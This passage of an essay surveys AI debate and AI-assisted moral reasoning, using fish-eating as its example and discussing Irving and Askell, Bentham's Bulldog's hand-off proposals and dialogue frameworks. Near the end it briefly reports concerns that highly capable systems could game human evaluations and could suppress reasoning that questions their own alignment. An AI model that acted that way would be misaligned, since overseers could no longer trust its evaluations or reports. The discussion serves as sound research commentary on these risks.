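The plan fails if skill at judging doesn't carry over to new subjects, and Irving and Askell list whether it does among the questions that experiments have to answer. They suggest that the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer better than knowledge of a subject, which often doesn't transfer.

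The evidence is indirect and mixed. Cooper and colleagues tested language models as judges of their critiques, and models with greater general ability tended to rate philosophical arguments more as Cooper did. Letting the models reason at length before answering usually didn't help. Claude Opus 4 accepted the bad objection about Aunt Dahlia and gave it 0.9 for strength. Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could score well just by recognising style, because the long critiques they wrote themselves were nearly all strong.

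The results for people are less encouraging. The Argentine students relied more on the majority when syllogisms of the same form were about abortion, and philosophers who specialised in the trolley problem were as easily swayed by the order of the cases as anyone else. In both studies, people's competence helped them less on a moral subject than one might have hoped, though neither study was about judging debates.

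A direct test would score the same people on both kinds of question. That requires a standard for scoring the moral answers, and Irving and Askell give an example of a partial one. In one experiment, employers were less likely to respond to a résumé if the applicant's name sounded African American. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. Similarly, a good judge of the fish question should give the same verdict whichever debater speaks first and not be swayed by how pretty the fish is.

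The size of the correlation would then matter a great deal. If skill follows a bell curve, the best tenth of judges on factual questions average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.7, we would expect them to average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on moral questions, which is better than 89% of people. With a correlation of 0.2, they would be better than only 64%, and choosing them for their record on facts would achieve little. No published experiment seems to have measured this correlation in people.

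### What would count as success

To say what a good moral verdict is, one needs a view about what moral claims are. Philosophers hold at least three.

*Moral realists* think some things are right or wrong whatever anybody believes. For them, a debate about whether eating fish is wrong succeeds if it leads the judge to the truth. It could fail even if everyone came away calm, well informed and unanimous. Realists can treat agreement among careful people as evidence, but they have no independent measurement to compare it with.

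*Constructivists* think that moral truths depend on what people would accept if they reasoned properly, for instance in reflective equilibrium. On this view, a debate succeeds if it brings the judge closer to the view she would hold with full information, plenty of time and no biases. Irving and Askell adopt something like this as their goal, and leave open whether there is also an objective good, because nobody could currently train an AI system on it. Researchers could partly test for this kind of success by giving some people several weeks and all the relevant facts, then checking whether a short debate moves others toward the views the first group reaches. But they would have to decide which ways of reflecting count as proper, and people disagree about that too.

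*Relativists* think that moral claims are true only relative to the standards of a culture or a person. On this view, a debate succeeds if the judge applies those standards correctly to the facts, so a Norwegian and a Jain could reach opposite verdicts on eating fish in two equally successful debates. Carlsmith does not adopt relativism, but he doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may just want AI systems to extend these practices in "our" way, which leaves open whose way counts as ours.

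All three would welcome a judge learning more about the nervous systems of fish or noticing a contradiction in her views. They disagree about how she should then decide how much a fish's pain matters, and the conditions for a demonstrable answer also aren't met at that step.

Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreement to persist even in reflective equilibrium. They suggest that an AI system that recognises such a disagreement could choose an action that is reasonable from every side's point of view, or take no action. This is sensible advice for a machine about to do something drastic, but it is less helpful to someone who already eats fish, because for her taking no action means continuing to eat it.

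### Could AI systems answer the questions themselves?

Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, goes well beyond AI debate in two essays published in 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that people should eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values in response to moral argument. Such systems might discover moral facts, if there are any. Otherwise, they could act on a compromise between moral theories, like a parliament in which each theory has as many seats as it would have supporters after ideal reflection.

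The obvious worry is that nobody could tell whether the systems had the right answers. The follow-up essay, *Can AI do philosophy?*, gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that find the right answers to important moral questions. It notes that people already know things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after they recede beyond the visible universe. This is true but not very reassuring, because that belief follows from physical theories that have passed many other tests, and we have no theory with a comparable record for judging how much a salmon's distress matters.

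Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that amounts to Irving and Askell's plan with AI systems in place of the human judges. Developers would build several very capable systems that reason in different ways. For example, some would give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to simple theories. The developers would see which systems did best in mathematics, science and forecasting, then ask those systems the moral questions.

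Two systems could have identical records on everything people can check, such as mathematics and forecasting, even if one gives the pain of fish no weight and the other gives it as much weight as human pain. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that good reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right intuitions to start from. He replies that very capable systems would probably lack some common human biases, such as a failure to grasp large numbers. Lacking that bias would help a system appreciate how many fish people farm, but it would not help the system decide how much each fish counts.

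Another plan in the essay is an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, regardless of their conclusions. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan assumes that people can recognise philosophy better than their own, much as Mercier and Sperber assume that people can recognise a good argument that they didn't think of.

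In a podcast discussion of these ideas, Forethought's Fin Moorhouse doubted that systems could evaluate one another in this way as well as the plan requires. Mistakes could accumulate over generations. If each generation had a 5% chance of mistaking fluent nonsense for depth and training its successor accordingly, the chance of this happening at least once in ten generations would be about 40%. Bentham's Bulldog also admits that the ideal follower of Kant may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading for skill would not favor either. The essay recommends trusting the systems where they agree. But systems that have learned from the same human writing may share its blind spots, such as its usual treatment of fish as food.

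Some critics doubt that the training would produce good philosophers. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that human evaluations are not safe once a system far more capable than the evaluators is trying to score well on them. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* warns that a system trained to align with human beings may suppress any reasoning that casts doubt on whether it should align with them. Such a system might argue poorly for the interests of fish when they conflict with ours.

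### Bringing out considerations without a verdict

A more modest use of AI argument is to show people what there is to consider and leave the decision to them. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) propose something similar in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*. They want people and AI systems to build arguments together, with the system exploring the possible ethical reasons without pressing for a particular judgment.

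In the main example, a user proposes to ban abortion on the grounds that all human beings have a right to life. The system asks about a woman's right to choose, then asks why one right should take precedence over the other, and later offers studies of the consequences. If the user also supports the death penalty, the system can point out the contradiction. She might reply that people who have taken a life lose their own right to it. The system has helped her state her view more exactly, but it hasn't told her whether the exception is justified. Much the same is true of the fish eater who says that dogs are special because they are companions.

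The system would find relevant considerations with templates for common kinds of argument, each with a list of questions. One template is for arguments that an action will, in certain circumstances, achieve a goal and so promote a value. Its sixteen questions include whether the action also harms some other value. In the case of eating salmon, this question leads from the pleasure of eating it to the way the salmon lived.

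Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues think zero-sum contests are unsuitable for this purpose, partly because participants are not allowed to attack their own arguments. For example, many farmed fish eat smaller fish caught in the wild, so producing one for a meal may kill others too. A system trying to win the case for eating fish has no reason to mention this, even though it would help someone think about the question.

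But a single helpful system might search less thoroughly for overlooked facts than two opponents would. Researchers could instead keep two opposing systems and have nobody pick a winner. They could then measure whether the person learned of relevant considerations she had missed, and whether she could state the best objection to her own view. Neither measure requires knowing whether eating fish is wrong.

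This proposal is untested. A system can also influence a decision without arguing for one. If it lists nine considerations about the suffering of fish and two about the people who earn their living from them, most readers will guess that it favors the fish. An opposing system could add to the shorter list, but someone would still have to decide when the list is long enough.
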